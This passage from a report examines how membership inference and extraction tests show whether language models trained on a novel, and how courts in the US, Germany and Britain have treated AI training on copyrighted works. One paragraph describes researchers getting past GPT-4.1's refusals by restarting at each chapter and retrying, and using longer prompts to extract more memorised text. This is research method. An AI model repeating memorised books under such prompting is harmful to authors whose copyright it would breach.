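In the first comparison, the newer models were easier to test, but the articles have the same problem with dates as WikiMIA. The second comparison avoids this by using two versions of each article, one from 2016 and one from 2024 or later, and there the newer models were slightly harder to test. But their training data runs to late 2023 and may include revisions made after 2016, which share more wording with the 2024 versions. That would push the AUC towards 0.5 even if OpenAI had done nothing to protect the models. The claim that the newer models are more robust therefore rests on a small difference that has another plausible explanation.

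### Close copies that exact matching misses

Extraction tests that count only exact matches miss close copies, and filters that block only exact matches let them through. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a filter that stops a model from reproducing its training data word for word, but the model still produced text that a reader would consider nearly identical.

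Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much exact matching misses. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact continuation and a 35.8% chance of writing either the exact continuation or one of two slightly different versions. They could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B exactly, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

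Developers can also train a model not to repeat text it has memorised. *ParaPO* (2025) does this by finding passages that a model can complete word for word, pairing each with a paraphrase, and training the model to prefer the paraphrase. An exact-match test on such a model could find few matches even though the model was trained on the original text.

### Copied plot and characters

A model can also copy a story without copying its sentences. Ahmed and colleagues extracted no text of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, but the model wrote its own version of the opening scene, with the same characters and events. They noticed similar copying in the output of all four models but did not measure it.

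CopyBench, a benchmark that Chen, Asai and colleagues published in 2024, measures non-literal copying separately from word-for-word copying. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) presents a framework meant for judging infringement under EU law. The framework uses a language model to compare the characters in two texts by their traits, development, background and motives. This comparison is intended to separate stock figures, such as a weary detective, from the details that make a character original.

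These measures can show how closely an output resembles a book, but the model may have learned a well-known plot from reviews.

### What a model trained only on paraphrases could write

If the developer trained only on a paraphrase of the novel, the model is very unlikely to write the original passages. Suppose the paraphrase kept 20 tokens of a 50-token passage and replaced the other 30, and the model has memorised the paraphrase so well that each kept token has a probability of 0.95. Suppose each of the 30 original tokens it replaced has a probability of 0.2. The chance that the model writes the original passage is then about 4 in 10²². If it had memorised the original equally well, the chance would be about 8%.

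The model might instead write long stretches of the paraphrase, but an exact-match test against her book would miss them. Comparing plot and characters might detect them, but could not distinguish a paraphrase from a detailed summary.

No published experiment appears to have measured how much of a book's wording, plot or characters a model reproduces after training only on paraphrases of it. The *Hubble* experiments come closest, but they tested single facts from short biographies.

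However, extraction can help rule out a claim that the developer used only paraphrases. If the model writes long, unquoted passages in the novelist's own words, her wording must have been in the training data in some form.

### When extraction fails

A failed extraction is weak evidence that the book was not in the training data, because most books in the training data cannot be extracted. Suppose a model reproduces long passages from one in ten of the books it trained on and from none of the books it didn't train on. If the novelist thought there was a 50% chance that the model had trained on her book, a failed test should lower her estimate only slightly, to about 47%.

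An attempt to extract text can also fail because of the method. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues obtained more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. The model sometimes answered a request that it had refused earlier, so a refusal does not show that the model hasn't memorised the text.

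Some memorised text is too improbable to appear in practice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors. For each pair, they counted a passage as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage of the later book, excluding quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found almost no sign that it had memorised another of the four, *Killer Instinct*. A tester with access to token probabilities can therefore find evidence of memorisation that generating text would miss, although each threshold here depends on a single comparison book and has no known false-positive rate.

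A failed extraction shows that a particular set of prompts, repeated a particular number of times, did not produce the book. If long prompts from many parts of the book also fail, ordinary users are unlikely to get its text from the same version of the model, whether or not the developer trained the model on the book.

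## What the result can support in a copyright claim

A positive membership test helps show that the developer trained the model on the work, which is one step in a copyright claim. The novelist must also own the copyright and show that the developer copied protected parts of her book, and she may have to answer a defence such as fair use. In five leading cases on AI training, the courts learned from company records, admissions and the models' output what the developers had used. None of the rulings rests on a membership inference attack.

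### What a claimant has to establish

Judge Bibas (2025) sets out the American test for copyright infringement in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, a dispute over a legal search tool. The claimant must own a valid copyright, and the defendant must have copied protectable parts of the work. Copying here means that the defendant actually used the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's protected expression. A claimant can prove actual use directly, or indirectly by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something similar.

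| Fact in dispute | Usual evidence | What a membership test adds |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant owns a valid copyright | Registration, contracts | Nothing |
| The developer copied the work | Download and purchase records, testimony | Indirect support |
| The model trained on the work | Dataset files, training records, admissions | Direct but uncertain evidence |
| The model or its output contains protected expression | Extracted passages compared with the work | Very little |
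| No exception applies | Source of the copy, purpose of the use, effect on the market | Nothing |

The developer carries the burden on fair use, the main American exception, so the claimant does not have to disprove it at the outset.

Proof of copying alone does not win a copyright case. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had planted invented entries in its directory, and four of them turned up in a competitor's. The Supreme Court still ruled for the competitor, because an alphabetical list of names and numbers is not original enough to protect. A claim over a text made up of facts could fail for the same reason, even if a membership test proved that the model was trained on it.

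In American and English civil cases, the claimant generally has to show that a fact is more likely than not. A flag from a membership test gets her there only if the book was fairly likely to be a member to begin with. By the precision formula, that starting probability p has to satisfy

$$p > \frac{FPR}{TPR + FPR}$$

With the best reference model in the OLMo 2 experiment, the reference ratio caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, so p would have to be above 21%. For a test that caught 20% of members, 5% would be enough. Judges do not calculate this way, but the formula shows how much a test depends on other evidence, such as proof that the developer downloaded a library containing the book. The 1% false positive rate could also be challenged on a commercial model. A pooled result is stronger, but it concerns a group of authors rather than one.

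The statistical question also differs from the legal one. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who collects a dataset and then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete a work from it. If the work is deleted, they treat the model as not having trained on it. They ask whether a dataset that still contains something very similar should count as not containing the work, and paraphrased training data raises this problem. If the developer deleted a novel and kept a paraphrase, a test for the novel's own wording should come out negative, even though the developer copied the novel to paraphrase it.

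A test may be most useful early in a dispute. In the United States, a claimant has to make her claim plausible before she can demand the developer's documents, and a well-run test is one way to support it. Once she has the documents, they are usually better evidence than the test of whether the model was trained on her text.

### Rewriting a book starts with a copy

To paraphrase the novelist's book with a language model, a developer must first have a copy on its own computers or a contractor's. Storing that file counts as copying under American and British law, even if the developer later trains its model only on the paraphrase.

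Judge William Alsup assessed the copies separately in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that three authors brought in San Francisco. In June 2025 he ruled that training Claude on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library was not. A developer that paraphrased all of those books before training would still have had to defend downloading them.

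A negative membership test therefore does not clear a developer. The novelist could have a claim over a pirated file that the developer never used for training, and no test on the model would detect that file.

But the argument about the first copy has limits. If the developer bought the book and scanned it, Alsup's reasoning favours the developer. The European Union allows copying for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) if the developer has lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. A developer might also have trained on somebody else's detailed study guide and may never have had a copy of the novel.

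A developer might also pay a contractor to do the rewriting. Ross Intelligence, the start-up in the case before Bibas, hired a company called LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused to license the content of Westlaw, its legal database. LegalEase's lawyers wrote about 25,000 training memos. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) notes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross did not dispute on appeal that LegalEase's actions counted as its own. Another developer might dispute responsibility for its contractor's actions.

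### When a paraphrase is itself a copy

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts or ideas. It covers more than the exact words because otherwise, as Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Hand explained that a play can be described in more and more general terms, from the full text to a bare statement of what it is about. Protection ends at some point along that series, and Hand thought nobody could fix that point in advance. Under American law, authors also have the exclusive right to make adaptations, including translations and abridgements.

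A paraphrase supports a novelist's claim better than a newspaper's. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), a federal appeals court considered a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher argued that the book tested only knowledge of facts, but the court replied that the show's writers had invented those facts. By that reasoning, a paraphrase that keeps Marta, the ferry office and the key in the harbour keeps part of the novelist's expression, while a paraphrase of a news report may keep little beyond the news.

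Two New York judges have applied these ideas to chatbot output. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let authors suing OpenAI proceed with a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of novels, including *A Game of Thrones*, were too similar to the books. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon did the same for news publishers suing the company Cohere over its summaries. Both judges were deciding only whether the claims were plausible, so neither ruling settles whether such summaries infringe.

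The *Ross* case comes closest to training on paraphrases. Westlaw's headnotes are short statements of the legal points in a judgment. LegalEase told its lawyers to turn headnotes into questions without simply copying and pasting them, and to pair each question with good and bad answers taken from judgments. The judgments are free of copyright, so a question might resemble a headnote only because both followed the same judgment.

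Bibas dealt with this by comparing each question with the headnote and the passage in the judgment. He treated a question closer to the headnote than to the judgment as strong circumstantial evidence that the lawyer had copied the headnote. He went through 2,830 headnotes and found that in 2,243 of them (79%) copying was so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree. He left the rest for trial.

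These were light rewordings. The real texts are sealed, so Bibas wrote his own example, in which the headnote defines originality and the question repeats that definition in nearly the same words. He ruled only on headnotes that the questions followed very closely, so it is unclear how he would have judged a rewriting that replaced most of the words. He also noted that the less protectable material a work contains, the more similar a copy has to be to infringe, so a copy of a headnote would have to be closer than a copy of a novel, which contains much more protectable material.

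Ross's main fair use defence was that the headnotes never reached its customers. It had turned them into numerical data, and the search tool returned only passages from judgments. Earlier courts had accepted such intermediate copying when a company copied a rival's software to learn how to make compatible products. Bibas distinguished those cases because they concerned computer code and the copying had been necessary to reach unprotected ideas. Ross could have written its own summaries or paid LegalEase to write them without using the headnotes.

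A developer that paraphrases novels could also argue that it wanted only the unprotected ideas. The same reply would apply, probably with more force, because the developer is unlikely to need one particular novel to teach a model about plot or dialogue. Bibas did count it in Ross's favour that the public never saw the headnotes, and that point would also help a developer whose model cannot reproduce a novel. But he gave more weight to the harm to Thomson Reuters's market, which included a potential market for AI training data. The nature of the work also favoured Ross, but novels take more creativity than headnotes, so a novelist would do better on that point than Thomson Reuters did.

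On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with Bibas that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the three-judge panel had repeatedly asked the wrong question, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the court refused on December 2 and that Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court.

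Lawyers disagree about whether the judges drew the line between fact and expression in the right place. Mondaq's *AI Training, Fair Use and the Burdens of Being First* presents the critics' argument that a headnote is useful only if it reflects the judgment accurately, so nobody should own most of its content. Dave Hansen argues in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which makes wording free to use if the idea can be put in only a few ways. Bibas's answer was that there are many ways to state a point of law. Even if the critics are right, their argument hardly helps a developer that paraphrased a novel, because a novelist's scene does not restate a public document.

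Ross's tool did not write text, and the appeals court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect claimants to try the court's reasoning in pending cases against chatbot developers. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, argues for the view in its title. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but the main cases against chatbot developers are in California and New York, where it is not binding.

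### What the courts relied on

| Case | Main ruling | How the court knew what the developer had used | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | San Francisco, June 2025 | Company records and admissions | Settlement of $1.5 billion, final approval in July 2026 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | San Francisco, June 2025 | Meta did not dispute using the books | The ruling left a claim over file sharing undecided |
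| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Philadelphia, September 2026 | Comparison of the training memos with the headnotes | Rehearing refused in December 2026 |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Munich, November 2025 | Use in training was not in dispute, and the output matched | Not final when the court ruled |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | London, November 2025 | Stability AI accepted that it had used some of the images | Permission to appeal in December 2025 |

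Ertan and colleagues point out that the judge in *Bartz* reached his decision without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour. They say the court found training on the books lawful, but they leave out the ruling against the pirated library, which led to the settlement. The Rio Times reported in November 2026, in "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training", that the settlement had received final approval in July. It comes to about $3,000, before legal fees, for each of roughly 480,000 books. An author qualified if Anthropic had downloaded her book from either of two pirate libraries and the book met conditions on copyright registration. She did not have to show that any model had trained on it, so a membership test would have been no use to her.

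*Kadrey v. Meta* shows how little a claimant may gain by proving training. Meta accepted that it had trained its Llama models on the books of the 13 authors who sued, but the authors still lost on fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, mainly because a model can flood the market with competing works, but these authors had offered almost no evidence of that harm. Llama also produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The authors needed sales figures and market studies to show harm to their market. A membership test would only have confirmed the training that Meta already accepted.

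The Munich case had the opposite outcome because the model could reproduce the works. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued over nine well-known songs. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright through both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers. The court said in its press release that it had compared the lyrics in the training data with the output, and that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. Extraction tests rely on the same reasoning, which the court applied here to texts much shorter than a novel.

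The German exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* interprets the judgment to mean that the exception can cover training only to the extent that the model does not memorise protected works. On that view, a developer that trained on paraphrases would have a better defence in Munich, provided the model had not memorised protected parts of the paraphrases either. The developer would still have to show that it obtained the originals lawfully and respected any opt-out.

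The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, described the Munich judgment as not yet final and thought an appeal very likely. The judges also referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, then pending at the EU's Court of Justice and expected to clarify how European copyright law treats these questions. A later decision in either case could change the German position.

In London a week earlier, Judge Joanna Smith had reached nearly the opposite view of what a model contains. Getty Images, a photograph agency, accused Stability AI of using its pictures to train an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had imported into Britain. Smith rejected this, finding that the model did not store or reproduce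 the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

A membership test would not have saved Getty's main claim, because it does not show where the developer trained the model. It also would not have settled the dispute over what a model contains. A score slightly higher than expected shows that training changed the model's predictions, but not that anyone could recover the work from the model.

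These five cases show why evidence from a membership test seldom comes up in court. A claimant does not need to infer that the developer used a work if the developer admits it or has to hand over its files. A judge in a case not covered here may have heard such evidence.

### The judge, the prosecutor and the accused

Ertan and colleagues consider a harder case, in which nobody admits anything. They describe the dispute as an exchange between three parties. A prosecutor has a suspect text, can query the model and claims that the text was in its training data. The accused is the developer, who may have reworded the data before training. A judge, who cannot see the data, has to decide by checking whether the test's score is above a fixed threshold. ("Prosecutor" is their term, although most copyright disputes are civil.)

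They link this arrangement to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made the admission of scientific evidence depend on its reliability. In their view, evidence cannot be reliable if the accused can defeat it by rewording the data. They therefore require that a score barely change when somebody paraphrases the text:

$$|A(x) - A(T(x))| < \varepsilon$$

Here A is the score under the model, x is the text, T is any rewording that preserves the meaning, and ε is a small number. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and a chapter scores 0.9. Every paraphrase of the chapter must then score above 0.8, so the judge would reach the same verdict on all of them. The paper presents this as a technical model, not a proposed legal standard.

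The formula keeps the model fixed and changes the text that the tester submits, but in the experiments they changed the training data and submitted the original text each time. The measured fall in detection therefore does not directly show how much one model's score varies between paraphrases of the same text.

The requirement also conflicts with the purpose of a copyright test, which is to show whether a developer used the claimant's text. Suppose two newspapers send reporters to the same council meeting, and the reporters write their accounts without seeing each other's. A developer trains only on the second account, and a test that works perfectly gives that account a score of 0.9. The first account reports the same facts, so it may count as a rewording of the second. If it does, the test must score it above 0.8 to satisfy the formula, and the first newspaper can accuse a developer that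 never used its article.

Ertan and colleagues define two texts as equivalent if an automatic measure of meaning rates them as close and training on one instead of the other leaves the model about as useful. This definition doesn't require one text to be a rewording of the other, even if they mean only such rewordings. An independent report of the same meeting might therefore meet both conditions, depending on the thresholds. They took their non-members from the same sources as their members and did not test independent accounts of the same events.

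Copyright protects expression and not only exact copies, and the stated reason for the requirement is that a test therefore has to look at meaning. But meaning includes facts and ideas, which copyright leaves free. A test that responded only to meaning would often respond to the part of a work that anyone may use. A test that gave every text the same score would also meet the requirement, so meeting it does not show that a test is accurate.

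A better requirement would be that a text's score stay high when the text is reworded but be low for an independent account of the same facts. The test would have to rely on details that a copier would reproduce and another reporter would not have, such as a mistake, an unusual choice of quotations or an invented detail. Bibas made a similar comparison when he considered whether the question was closer to the headnote than to their common source. An experimenter could train a language model on one newspaper's reports, then score other newspapers' reports of the same events. If those scored as high as the training reports, the test would be detecting the events reported and not copying from the newspaper.

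The objection is weaker for a novel, because no other author will independently invent Marta and her key. But a model could still have learned about them from reviews and plot summaries, just as it could have learned the facts of a news story from a second newspaper.

Rewording the training data mainly causes a membership test to miss texts the model was trained on, so a positive result can still be good evidence against a developer who did not reword them. The judgment in *Daubert* lists several considerations, among them whether anyone has tested the method, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether specialists accept it. The error rate is a more serious problem for a membership test than paraphrase, because a wrong estimate of it can lead to a false accusation.

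The judge in the protocol also has less information than a real one. Ertan and colleagues assume that training data may be unavailable even in litigation, because of trade secrets, privacy law or contracts. American courts have often overcome these obstacles. A real judge can also weigh a test together with emails, download records and testimony, and does not have to decide by one threshold.

### Inspection, public summaries and presumptions

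In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other, which can include training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed on a procedure that let their experts examine the data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. *The New York Times* searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. The newspaper's lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours on this when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the results in November 2024.

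An inspector who searches for the novelist's sentences will find an exact copy but will probably miss a paraphrase. She should also ask for the records of the rewriting: the source files, the instructions to the language model, and any table that links each output to its source. Because the developer needed the original to make the paraphrase, these records may be easier to interpret than any test score. Some may no longer exist, since developers sometimes delete data. OpenAI, for example, deleted two collections of books in 2022, before the first authors sued. When a developer has deleted its data, evidence from the model itself becomes more important.

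The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure without a lawsuit. Anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. This duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2, 2027. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026. Under the Commission's template, providers are asked to name the largest public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but they need not list individual works.

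The novelist could thus learn that a developer used a dataset known to contain her book, which would raise the starting probability in the formula above, but she could not look up the book itself. Paraphrases are harder to trace. They would presumably belong in the template's section on synthetic data, but a general entry there would not tell her whose books the developer had rewritten. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level description of their datasets and state whether these include copyrighted material.

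Some legislators want to shift the burden of proof to developers in some cases. In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work demand the training records through a court clerk. If the developer did not comply, the court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. French senators introduced a bill in December 2025 under which courts would presume that a developer had used a work if some indication, such as a feature of the model's output, made that likely. Neither bill can help a claimant until it becomes law, so a claimant would need to check its current status before relying on it.

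Under the French proposal, a positive membership test might count as such an indication, a role these tests have not had in the five cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, a publisher that tested 300 titles would expect three flags from a model trained on none of them. If a single flag were enough, the publisher could force almost any developer to account for its training data. A court could avoid this by requiring a result corrected for the number of titles tested across the whole catalogue, a mark that the publisher had placed in the text before publication, or a long passage of the text in the model's output.

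A developer could still rebut a presumption of use with its records. The argument for the presumption is that the developer knows what it used, while the novelist can only estimate it. The presumption would also help rights holders somewhat against paraphrasing, because a developer would have to explain where its rewritten texts came from. The argument against it is that a small developer that kept poor records, or relied on a public dataset it never checked, could lose a case over a book it did not use.
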